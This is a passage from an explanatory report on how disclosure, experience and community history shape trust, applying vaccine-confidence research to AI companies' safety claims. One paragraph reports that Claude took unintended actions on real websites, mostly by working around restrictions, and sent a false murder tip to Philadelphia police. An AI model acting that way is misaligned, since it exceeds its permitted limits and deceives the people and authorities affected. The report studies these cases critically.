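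In a smaller survey, *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) showed the CDC's web page about the pause to 557 unvaccinated people while the pause was still in force. Nearly half said it had reduced their confidence in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But about two thirds reported no change in their confidence in COVID-19 vaccines generally, and three quarters reported no change in their intention to get one of the two main alternatives. For most people, then, any loss of confidence was limited to the vaccine that had the problem, as calibrated trust would require.

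The CDC's page mentioned only "a small number of reports" of clots. When Mishra and Dexter asked people to guess the number, 47% of one group guessed 100 or more, as did 69% of another group that included only people with neutral or negative views of the vaccines. The CDC could have prevented this by giving the actual number, six. A company that reports "a small number" of incidents with its AI agents may likewise leave readers imagining hundreds.

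Similarly, *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* compares two waves of a Danish survey and reports that willingness to get vaccinated held up when people became worried about the AstraZeneca vaccine.

The American pause differed from the Philippine scare in several ways that could explain the milder reaction. The authorities acted within months of the vaccine's introduction, the people affected were adults, and anyone worried could choose another vaccine. Salmon and colleagues credit transparent communication, but they had no comparison group whose authorities had kept quiet.

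### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and to rate how much each of 45 pieces of news would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up, generally changed their trust much more than good news, such as careful staff training. The good news that raised trust most was the creation of a local board with legal power to shut down the plant.

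Slovic gave several reasons for the difference. People notice an accident or a lie because it is a definite event, but they are much less likely to notice a year without accidents. They also tend to find bad news more believable than good news. Those who distrust a plant's managers avoid them, so they miss experiences that might have changed their minds.

Later researchers found the same pattern, but not everywhere. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked British people about genetically modified food. Bad news again affected trust more than good news did on average, but the size of the difference depended on what people already thought of the technology. This suggests that some of Slovic's result came from students who already disliked nuclear power and took bad news as confirmation. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity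 and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, found that the difference also depended on how specific the news was and how dangerous people thought the industry was. News of a specific accident is likely to affect trust more than news of a vague policy, even if people weigh good and bad news equally.

All these studies asked people to predict their own reactions to single pieces of news. The Philippine surveys measured opinions before and after a real crisis. Confidence had only partly recovered two years later, which fits Slovic's claim reasonably well. But de Figueiredo and colleagues also found that confidence in vaccines rose in France, India and Mexico between 2015 and 2019, so a public's trust can grow within a few years.

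Slovic's finding implies that when a company admits a fault, people may notice the bad news about its product more than the good news about its honesty. Petersen's results suggest that people can judge honesty and the product separately, at least for a health authority and a vaccine.

### Warnings on AI systems

Chatbots often agree with their users too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether admitting this fault protects people from it. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A quarter of the participants saw no warning. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it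 might agree with users when they were wrong, and the third added to both that this could harm users' relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The warning about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Both effects are small. Even for the larger one, the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot's morals less than about 57% of people who saw no warning did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

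The warnings did not clearly make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence, so they may give a false sense of protection.

The experiment shows that the warnings had at most a small effect on the chatbot's influence, but it doesn't show that they affected trust much more. The flattery warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 standard deviations and their trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11. The drop in trust was only just statistically significant, and the drop in belief was not significant.

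Participants rated the chatbot but not the company behind it. Petersen and colleagues found that admitting a vaccine's drawbacks lowered acceptance of the vaccine but raised trust in the health authority. A warning on a chatbot could also lower trust in the product and raise trust in its maker, but this experiment couldn't have detected the effect on the maker.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that AI disclaimers can even create overconfidence, because users take them as a sign of honesty. The evidence is very thin and comes from written comments, including one from a person who said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The study had only 52 participants, and where the disclaimer appeared made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them. They rated that influence at 3.1 out of 5 even for texts without a disclaimer, so they can't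 have understood the question as Todkar intended.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific admission in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI tool that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could change the tool's answer a great deal. This group rated its trust in the tool's predictions at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for a group that had received little information.

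The first group's higher trust may not have come from admitting the weakness, because that group had also seen examples of the tool at work and the second had not. A fairer comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of examples without the admission. They rated their trust at about 0.71, too close to the first group's 0.73 to show any effect. The admission therefore did not visibly lower trust, and the examples may explain part of the difference between the first two groups.

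Ventura and colleagues also assigned people to different sets of 15 photos, on some of which the tool did better than on others. They concluded that the photos affected how closely trust matched the tool's performance more than the introduction did. That is partly because the match changes whenever the tool's performance does, even if people's trust stays the same. For trust alone, the photos accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for a further 5.4%. Trust did not become better calibrated as people worked through the photos, unsurprisingly, since they never learned which predictions were correct.

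### Early and late disclosure

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues compared admitting AI use at once with having it revealed later. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 Americans four health messages from the CDC, on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some people saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw no label, or one denying that the CDC had used AI. A final group saw no label but afterwards read that, according to news reports, the CDC used AI for such messages and had chosen not to say so. All the messages were in fact ordinary CDC posts.

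The early label lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Long and colleagues also report that people who saw it learned 17% less, but that figure appears to describe the odds of answering a question correctly. For someone with the average score of 6.3 out of 8, it amounts to a drop of about a quarter of a question.

People who found out afterwards rated the CDC itself half a point lower on trustworthiness than people who had known from the start. The paper is inconsistent about whether the early label also lowered trust. Its results report that disclosure lowered trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but its discussion says that early disclosure had no effect on the CDC.

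The difference matters to an organisation tempted to keep quiet. If early disclosure lowers trust by 0.18 points and discovery lowers it by 0.68, half a point more, then silence loses less trust on average as long as the chance of discovery is below about 26%. If early disclosure does not lower trust at all, any chance of discovery makes silence the worse choice. Participants who had no label did not suspect AI, so an organisation might well think it was unlikely to be found out.

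The late group learned both that the CDC had hidden its use of AI and that journalists had exposed it. An organisation that confessed late but voluntarily might do better. The subject was also fairly harmless, and people might react more strongly if a company had hidden a dangerous fault.

### Cruise and the Philadelphia police

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early public account described the collision but left out the dragging.

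California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the full video at their first meeting, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but had internet problems, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

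The officials reacted severely, but the department said it suspended Cruise both because its cars were unsafe and because it had misrepresented their safety, so it's impossible to tell how much of the penalty was for the concealment. There is much less evidence about how the public reacted. In yearly surveys by the American Automobile Association, 68% of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles in early 2023, and 66% in early 2024. The crash and the cover-up do not seem to have made Americans in general more afraid. But the surveys did not include questions about Cruise, and people in San Francisco, who shared the streets with its cars, may have reacted differently.

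Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

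In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Their complaint covers two failings. A company that takes weeks to notice what its model has done lacks competence, and one that notices but waits to disclose it lacks honesty. Publishing the incident answers some of the concern about honesty but makes the problem of competence more visible. Anthropic's disclosure also differed from the late one in Long's experiment because Anthropic published the report itself.

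The police's response doesn't show whether the report raised or lowered the public's trust in Anthropic. The police had a direct reason to be angry because they had received a false murder tip. A Philadelphian who only read about it might have thought worse of the company for the delay, or better of it for owning up. Quinnipiac's poll on AI company leaders came out nine days before the report, so it can't show the effect either.

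## Why do people use AI systems whose makers they distrust?

Many people use an AI system because it is useful, is free or comes with their job, and none of these reasons requires them to believe its maker's safety claims. Vaccine researchers would call most of these reasons convenience. Complacency matters too, although people who see no danger in a disease tend to skip the vaccine, while those who see no danger in an AI system have one less reason to avoid it.

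### Little need and little danger

The danger of a disease creates the need for a vaccine. *Increasing Vaccination* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2017), a review of the psychology of vaccination, found that people who felt at risk from a disease were reliably more likely to have had the vaccine. With AI, someone may feel a great need for the product and see no danger in it, or the other way round.

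Ruth's uncle, a retired lorry driver, doesn't need an AI assistant, so being told that one is safe gives him no reason to try it. He would appear in a survey as a non-user, and a company that assumed he distrusted the assistant might waste a lot of effort reassuring him.

Other non-users have thought a great deal about AI. Georgia Tech's August 2025 essay *‘AI Veganism’* compares people who refuse to use AI with vegans. Some object that companies trained their models on writers' and artists' work without consent, some worry about electricity and water use, and some students fear that AI would make them lazy. Students are usually among the first to take up a new technology, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their refusal. Neither a simpler app nor an assurance that the risk of catastrophe is low would address any of these objections.

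Ruth's nephew uses a chatbot for everything and has never thought it could hurt anyone, so he has no reason to open a system card. He would probably not notice if next year's card reported a higher risk, and his use therefore puts no pressure on the company to keep the risk down.

Good safeguards could add to this complacency, just as successful vaccines make people complacent about disease. If a company stops every attempt to misuse its model, the public sees no disasters and may conclude that there was never much to prevent. But the public also sees no disasters from a careless company that has been lucky so far.

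### Which dangers move people

People can be complacent about one danger from AI and alarmed about another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI risks on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling.

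Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and more consistently than any other theme. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but does not measure how strongly any of them moves people. Someone who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. The researchers did not check whether anyone changed their mind or signed anything. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one could drag down the theme's average, as happened with mental health, where people disliked a line about an AI therapist. The team included members of the Seismic Foundation, a campaigning organisation that wants more public pressure for AI regulation. It was looking for messages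 that work, so it had reason to test carefully, but its interest in the result also gives others reason to repeat the test.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and take less interest in dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI. A simpler explanation is that many people consider extinction unlikely and losing a job quite likely.

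Either way, the result suggests that agreement with an assurance about distant risks may not mean much. Developers' risk reports focus on catastrophes. A reader who already thinks a catastrophe is far-fetched will readily accept that the risk is low, without weighing the evidence or trusting the company. Ruth accepts it for much the same reason. She would read a promise about junior bookkeeping jobs far more closely, and might well reject it.

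### Making vaccination easier

Brewer and colleagues compared three ways of increasing vaccination where vaccines are available and affordable: changing what people think and feel, using social influences such as the example of other parents, and acting on behaviour directly through reminders, appointments made in advance, payments and requirements. The direct methods had by far the most evidence and worked best.

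Few randomised trials had changed what people thought or felt about vaccines, and those few had raised vaccination very little. The review therefore shows that researchers had not found a good way to increase vaccination by changing beliefs, but beliefs may still affect whether people get vaccinated. In the later Czech trial, charts of doctors' opinions raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, which shows that information can sometimes work as well as a good reminder.

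*Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports two of the best-known reminder trials, both run at UCLA Health, a Californian health system. In February 2021, UCLA Health was inviting patients, most of them over 65, to book a vaccination. The day after the invitation, the researchers texted a booking link to a random four fifths of those who had not yet booked. About a week later, they ran a second trial with those who still had not booked.

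Pharmacy chains have made much larger trials possible. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022) compared 22 different texts about flu vaccination at Walmart, and *A guide to megastudies* reports that all of them did better than no text. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested eight sets of texts about COVID-19 boosters on CVS patients who had already had their first course of the vaccine.

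| Trial | People | Vaccinated without the text | Increase with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health, first text | 93,354 | 13.9% | 3.6 points |
| UCLA Health, second text | 67,092 | 6.2% | 1.1 points |
| Walmart, flu | 689,693 | about 29% | 2.0 points |
| CVS, COVID-19 booster | 3.66 million | about 5% | 1.05 points |

A text costs almost nothing, so even one extra vaccination per hundred people is a good return. But most people who received a text did not act on it. The first UCLA text also worked better on patients who had recently had a flu vaccine than on others, which suggests that it mainly helped willing people follow through.

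Without the first text, some of the UCLA patients would have been vaccinated elsewhere. When Dai and colleagues counted vaccinations at any location, the text's effect fell from 3.6 percentage points to 2.1. Similarly, an AI company that puts its assistant on every new phone might gain many users from its competitors without persuading anyone new to use AI.

These trials also compared information with convenience. Some of the UCLA texts linked to a two-minute video about the disease and the vaccine, but the video had no detectable added effect on vaccinations. Fewer than 21% of the patients who could watch it did. Texts that told patients to "claim your dose" raised vaccinations by a further 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers showed the same messages to 3,181 people online and asked about their intentions, the video slightly raised stated interest, while the "claim your dose" wording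 made no clear difference. Almost all the experiments on AI labels and warnings measured stated trust or intentions, so they could be just as misleading about what people would do.

A CVS text telling patients that infection rates were high in their own county made the danger local, but it raised booster uptake within 30 days by only about 0.1 percentage points more than the basic reminder did, and the difference had disappeared by 90 days. Links to facts about boosters and a pharmacist's phone number did no better than the basic reminder.

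More convenience did not always help. Milkman and colleagues texted 50,000 patients an offer of a free return trip to the pharmacy by Lyft, a taxi app, but these patients were no more likely to get a booster than those sent a basic reminder. Behavioural scientists and members of the public had predicted that the ride offer would work better than the other texts. Removing an obstacle helps only the people it was stopping, and few of these patients can have lacked transport, since all of them had managed to get vaccinated before.

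### AI that is free, built in or required

AI companies and employers have removed most of the obstacles that reminders are meant to overcome. Many chatbots are free to try. Some software turns on AI features by default, so people must act to avoid them, whereas a patient must act to get a vaccine. Milkman and colleagues cite research showing that many more people save for a pension or become organ donors when that is the default. A built-in assistant could gain users in the same way, including people who would never have looked for one.

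Employers can go further and require people to use AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Behavioral Science Can Help World Leaders Reach Vaccination Goals* lists requirements, such as making vaccination a condition of a healthcare job, among the methods that raise vaccination. A requirement can work without changing anyone's opinion, although some people may still refuse. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* describes a trial among people who had to comply with a health system's vaccination policy. Among those who complied, a text about a reserved appointment led people to do so an average of 2.4 days sooner. But by the last week before the deadline, about 47% had complied whether or not they had received the text. An employer who saw only the early figures might have thought that the text had persuaded more people to get vaccinated.

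Ruth's firm could make the same mistake. Suppose that in January, 40 of its 100 office staff choose to use the AI assistant, and 50 believe the maker's claim that it is safe. In June the firm builds the assistant into its accounting software, and by December 90 people use it. Meanwhile, a news story about a data leak has cut the number who believe the claim to 35, so at least 55 of the 90 users do not believe it.

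Gillespie and colleagues found that willingness to rely on AI fell in most of 17 countries while use rose, so something similar may have happened more widely. Both can happen at once because ease and usefulness can increase use by more than lost trust reduces it. We could learn more about people's beliefs from their use of AI if they could switch freely between two equally good and convenient assistants, one of which had just received a worse safety report. We can't infer anything about people's beliefs from their use of AI if they have no way to opt out.

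People may also trust a tool to work without trusting the values behind it. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, surveyed students about voice assistants and a representative sample of Americans about smart technologies in general. They separated trust in the technology's functioning from what they called human-like trust, which concerns the values and ethics built into the technology. Both were associated with stronger intentions to use the technology, but trust in its functioning mattered more.

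In both surveys, trust was linked to use indirectly. People who trusted the technology more found it more useful and liked it better, and people who found it useful and liked it were more willing to use it. If trust works this way, a very useful product could attract people who have little trust in it. But the surveys could not show which way the influence ran, and people may come to trust whatever they find useful. Both surveys also date from before ChatGPT, when an AI product was more likely to be a smart speaker than an agent with access to a firm's accounts.

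### Following advice one distrusts

Convenience explains why Ruth opens the assistant, but not why people act on an assistant's answers when they have reason to think it unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this.

In the first, 123 American students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model, introduced only as "an advisor". The researchers had told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and learned the correct one. In the fifth, the model disagreed with every student,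 on a question that student had felt unsure about.

Students whose assistant had always been right adopted its answer 95% of the time in that last conversation. Those whose assistant had been wrong all four times still did so 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected if they had switched by chance. They did this even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the assistant that had always been right.

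In the second experiment, students weren't shown the correct answers, so they never found out how accurate the assistant had been. In the third, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to questions that students had answered correctly and with great confidence. Only some of these students, chosen at random, were shown the correct answers along the way. The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

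| Last question | Assistant's record | Students learned the answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student confident and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students weren't given the answers, an assistant that was always right influenced them no more than one that was always wrong (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). Students who could see the answers did adjust to the assistant's record, and did so most when they already felt confident.

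Some of this behavior is more reasonable than it looks. A student with almost no idea of the answer loses little by taking a suggestion, and the students weren't paid for being right. In the first experiment, the assistant's last answer was correct for about half of them, so following it did not make them much less accurate. The researchers also told the model to be as persuasive as it could, even if it had to use false information, and ordinary assistants aren't given that instruction. The conversations lasted only minutes and were mostly about science questions, and people might be more careful when their savings are at stake.

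Even so, the 2.5 rating and the 61% together are direct evidence that people can distrust an adviser and still do what it suggests. But participants distrusted the assistant's accuracy, and the experiments did not include a company or a safety claim. If people keep relying on an assistant after seeing it fail, distrust of a distant company seems even less likely to stop them, but the experiments did not test this.

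Students who had seen the assistant's errors also could not tell whether these were honest mistakes or whether someone had told the assistant to mislead them. They thought the two explanations were about equally likely. A user who notices an AI system's error may therefore learn that the system is unreliable without learning whether its maker is dishonest.

### Does experience earn trust?

A more favourable explanation is that people start out wary, use the system, find that it works and come to trust it for good reason. Their distrust of the maker may be an opinion they formed before using the system and have not revised since.

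Jones and colleagues found little support for this in their fourth experiment, which compared AI advisers with human ones. In the first conversation in which the AI disagreed with them, before it had any record, people sided with it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the human advisers. After four correct answers, they sided with the AI 90% of the time, which was not clearly higher. An unplanned comparison that adjusted for how often the AI was arguing for the truth did show a rise, from 74% to 90%. On the whole, trust in the AI started high and fell when people saw it fail.

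Driverless taxis seem a better case for learning by experience, because many people are afraid of them at first and a passenger can see how the car drives. But higher trust among riders than non-riders wouldn't show that riding builds trust, because people who already trust the taxis may be more likely to ride. Suppose that 66 of every 100 people in a city are afraid of driverless taxis, the same share as among American drivers asked about self-driving vehicles in early 2024. If half of the 34 unafraid people and three of the fearful ones take a ride, 85% of riders will be unafraid, compared with 21% of non-riders, even if no ride changes anybody's mind.

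A researcher could avoid this problem by offering free rides to a random half of a group who had never taken one. The researcher would then compare everyone who was offered a ride, including those who declined, with everyone who was not, because comparing only the people who accepted would bring the problem back.

Even if rides build trust, they may build too much. A passenger can learn from a few trips whether the car brakes smoothly and finds the right address, but serious crashes are too rare for a few trips to show how likely they are. Suppose a safe taxi has a serious crash once in 100,000 rides and a dangerous one once in 10,000, and a passenger thinks her taxi is equally likely to be either kind. Fifty rides without a crash should raise her estimate that it is the safe kind from 50% to about 50.1%. If she feels far more confident than that, she is probably judging the risk of a crash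 by the comfort of the ride.

Chatbot users have even less to go on, because they can learn almost nothing about the risk of a catastrophe from a year of getting good recipes. To judge that risk, they still need someone else's word, whether or not they trust the source.

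## Why do communities respond differently to the same assurance?

A community that doctors or officials once deceived has more reason than its neighbours to doubt the same assurance. Economists have tried to measure how such deceptions affected people's use of medicine in the United States and Pakistan. The evidence on AI comes mostly from surveys, which show large differences between countries, political parties and age groups but much less about their causes.

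### The Tuskegee study

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the effects of untreated syphilis. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, reports that 399 of them had the disease. Survivors later said they had believed the doctors were treating them for "bad blood". The doctors withheld penicillin, the standard treatment from the mid-1940s, and discouraged the men from consulting anyone else. The public found out in 1972 from an Associated Press report.

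Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the 1972 news of the Tuskegee syphilis study kept other Black men away from doctors. They couldn't simply compare the years before and after 1972, because hospitals were desegregating and public health insurance was expanding at the same time. So they also compared Black men with other groups, and places near Tuskegee with places further away.

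Suppose that after 1972, Black men near Tuskegee made two fewer doctor visits a year, while white men there made half a visit fewer. The gap between them grew by 1.5 visits. If the gap grew by only 0.1 far from Tuskegee, the estimated effect of the news about the syphilis study is the other 1.4 visits. Changes that affected everyone near Tuskegee cancel out, and so do changes that affected Black men nationwide.

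In the real data, on people aged 45 to 74, living one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee meant 1.29 fewer visits a year for Black men relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a fall of 20% to 30%. Black men also became less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, which makes sense if they had waited until they were sicker. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the news cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

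The method would give the wrong result if something else harmed Black men in particular near Tuskegee in the 1970s, such as a loss of unskilled jobs. Alsan and Wanamaker allowed for unemployment, but they used the 1970 census because yearly figures covered only 11 states. They also repeated the calculation with every other area in place of Tuskegee, and the effect was larger for Tuskegee than for 92% to 98% of the other areas. Their evidence about trust itself is weaker. In a 1998 survey, Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee trusted doctors less, but one survey 26 years after the news can't show whether their trust had fallen.

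Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, re-examined the data and rejected the conclusion about deaths. He finds it plausible that the abuse created mistrust, but argues that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods and offer no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised Black men's mortality. The figure of 1.4 years is therefore too contested to use as a measure of the harm caused by an abuse of trust. The estimates for doctor's visits don't require linking missed visits to deaths, but they come from the same kind of comparison, so a flaw in the method could affect them too.

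### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In March 2011, a Pakistani doctor working for the CIA began offering hepatitis B vaccine to children in Abbottabad. The CIA wanted DNA from children in a compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The health workers the doctor hired did not know this. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and in July the Guardian revealed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban then told people that health workers were CIA spies and that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

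Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children old enough to have been vaccinated before the news with younger children, both in districts with strong support for Islamist parties and in districts with little. Parents in strongly Islamist districts had probably heard more of the Taliban's claims and were probably readier to believe them. If vaccination had fallen equally everywhere, for instance because of a national shortage, the difference between older and younger children would have been the same in both groups of districts.

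Vaccination fell by between 23% and 39% in districts in the 90th percentile for Islamist support, relative to districts in the 10th percentile. In their summary of the study, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann report that vaccination rates stayed stable where support was low. Districts also had 0.8 more polio cases for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, enough to double the average.

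Vaccination seems to have fallen because parents lost trust, rather than because vaccinators stayed away. According to government records, vaccination drives were about as intensive in strongly Islamist districts as elsewhere. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor. And vaccination fell more among girls than among boys, as one would expect if some parents believed a rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls.

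This evidence that a deception can change what people do is stronger than the Tuskegee estimates. It doesn't show how much harm the CIA's ruse would have done on its own, because the Taliban's propaganda followed so quickly. The same news was available across the country, but its effect depended on who passed it on. The falls were concentrated in districts where many people did not use or trust mainstream media and relied more on religious leaders or word of mouth.

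The hepatitis B vaccine was real, but proof of its safety would not have reassured parents who feared the vaccinators' purpose. An AI company could face the same problem if an intelligence agency used its chatbot to identify dissidents. Test results showing that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes would not reassure people who were afraid of who was reading their conversations.

### Party loyalty

American Republicans and Democrats came to differ over COVID-19 vaccines without any comparable difference in how doctors had treated them. In October 2020, when Donald Trump was president and no vaccine had been approved, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, Kamala Harris, said she would take one on doctors' advice but not on Trump's. That month, Baxter-King and colleagues found that an endorsement by Trump made Democrats less willing to take a vaccine. In 2021, when Joe Biden's government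 was running the vaccination programme, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to refuse.

Trust in the CDC also shifted along party lines after Trump returned to office, but confidence in long-established childhood vaccines stayed high in both parties. Party affiliation therefore seems to matter most for products that are new to people.

Trust in AI regulation already divides along party lines too. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. In most of the 25 countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the European Union to regulate AI,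 compared with 78% of everyone else.

These party gaps concern the regulator more than the technology. Gottfried and colleagues' 2026 Pew survey also found the parties moving apart on AI companies, but less than on the government. A party gap in AI use, or in belief in a safety claim about a particular model, would be a closer parallel with COVID-19, but none of these polls measured either. If a Democrat wins the presidency and the parties swap their opinions of AI regulation, that would be good evidence that the answers reflect party loyalty more than judgment of the rules.

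### Trust in government across countries

In Pew's 25-country survey, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. The share of adults who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, which was not itself surveyed.

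People judged foreign regulators partly by their general opinion of the regulator's country. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, but only 12% of those with an unfavourable view did. If an American safety institute published the same report worldwide, initial trust in the institute would therefore vary widely from place to place.

Low trust in government might also explain why some countries worry more about AI itself. Greece fits this pattern, since trust is low there and concern is high. But in Australia, about two thirds or more trusted their country to regulate AI, and about half were still mainly concerned. Within 19 of the countries, people who were excited about AI trusted the regulator more than people who were concerned. Good regulation may calm people, or enthusiasts may think well of everything to do with AI.

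In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) looked at trust in different sources separately. They used World Values Survey responses from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who were asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They then used a machine-learning model to predict each person's answer from their answers to other questions. Given two people with opposite views, the model correctly identified who held which view 77% of the time.

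The best predictor of whether people thought well of AI was the belief that science and technology make the world better. The model was still right 75% of the time without that question, because other answers held much of the same information. People who were comfortable with experts making decisions, or who had confidence in social media, were more likely to think well of AI. People who had more confidence in government than others in their country were sometimes less likely to think well of it, once the model accounted for their other answers.

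Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways trust in institutions could affect opinions of AI. People who trust their institutions may expect them to manage AI well. But people who distrust them may welcome AI as a replacement. For example, someone tired of bribing a permit clerk might rather deal with a machine. If both happen, greater trust in government would raise acceptance of AI in some places and lower it in others. The survey had no question about what people wanted AI to replace, so it couldn't test this.

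Patterns from one group of countries also failed to hold in others. When Flanders and Nungsari trained the model on 23 countries and tested it on the remaining one, it did little better than random guessing in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. These four countries had the least faith in science on average, but 66% of those with an opinion thought AI was good for humanity, more than in the other two groups of countries. In a group of mostly richer and more secular countries, each standard deviation of faith in science raised the chance of a favourable answer by about 14 percentage points. The four countries showed no clear link between the two, so a campaign that presented AI as scientific progress might persuade people in Sweden but have little effect in Morocco.

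But people in the same community often disagree about AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into 11 groups with similar values and circumstances, such as religious traditionalists or secular liberals. Differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinions of AI, and the rest was among people in the same group. The analysis was exploratory, and only one of its findings about differences between groups held up in all the researchers' checks, which was that faith in science was more strongly linked to opinions of AI in some groups than in others.

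### Economic hopes and survey answers

People in poorer countries may think better of AI because they expect to gain more from it. Gillespie and colleagues' model linked expected benefits with acceptance. But favourable opinion doesn't simply rise as countries get poorer. In the World Values Survey, 57% of those with an opinion were favourable in a middle group that included Kenya, Peru and Pakistan, compared with 61% in the mostly richer, secular group. Within several of the 11 groups, people with more education and money thought better of AI than their compatriots did, perhaps because they expected to gain from it.

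Some of the gap between countries may come from survey methods. Flanders and Nungsari's percentages leave out people who had never heard of AI or gave no opinion. About 12% of the full sample had not heard of AI, and Flanders and Nungsari note that people with an opinion were an especially selective group in Indonesia and Egypt. If people who had heard of AI were also the most likely to benefit from it, the 66% would overstate how favourable these countries were.

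Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia and Israel, the three countries with the highest trust in their own regulation, but by telephone in most of Europe. People may be more polite about their country when speaking to an interviewer in person. That can't be the whole explanation, since Pew also interviewed Brazilians face to face and about half of them were mainly concerned about AI.

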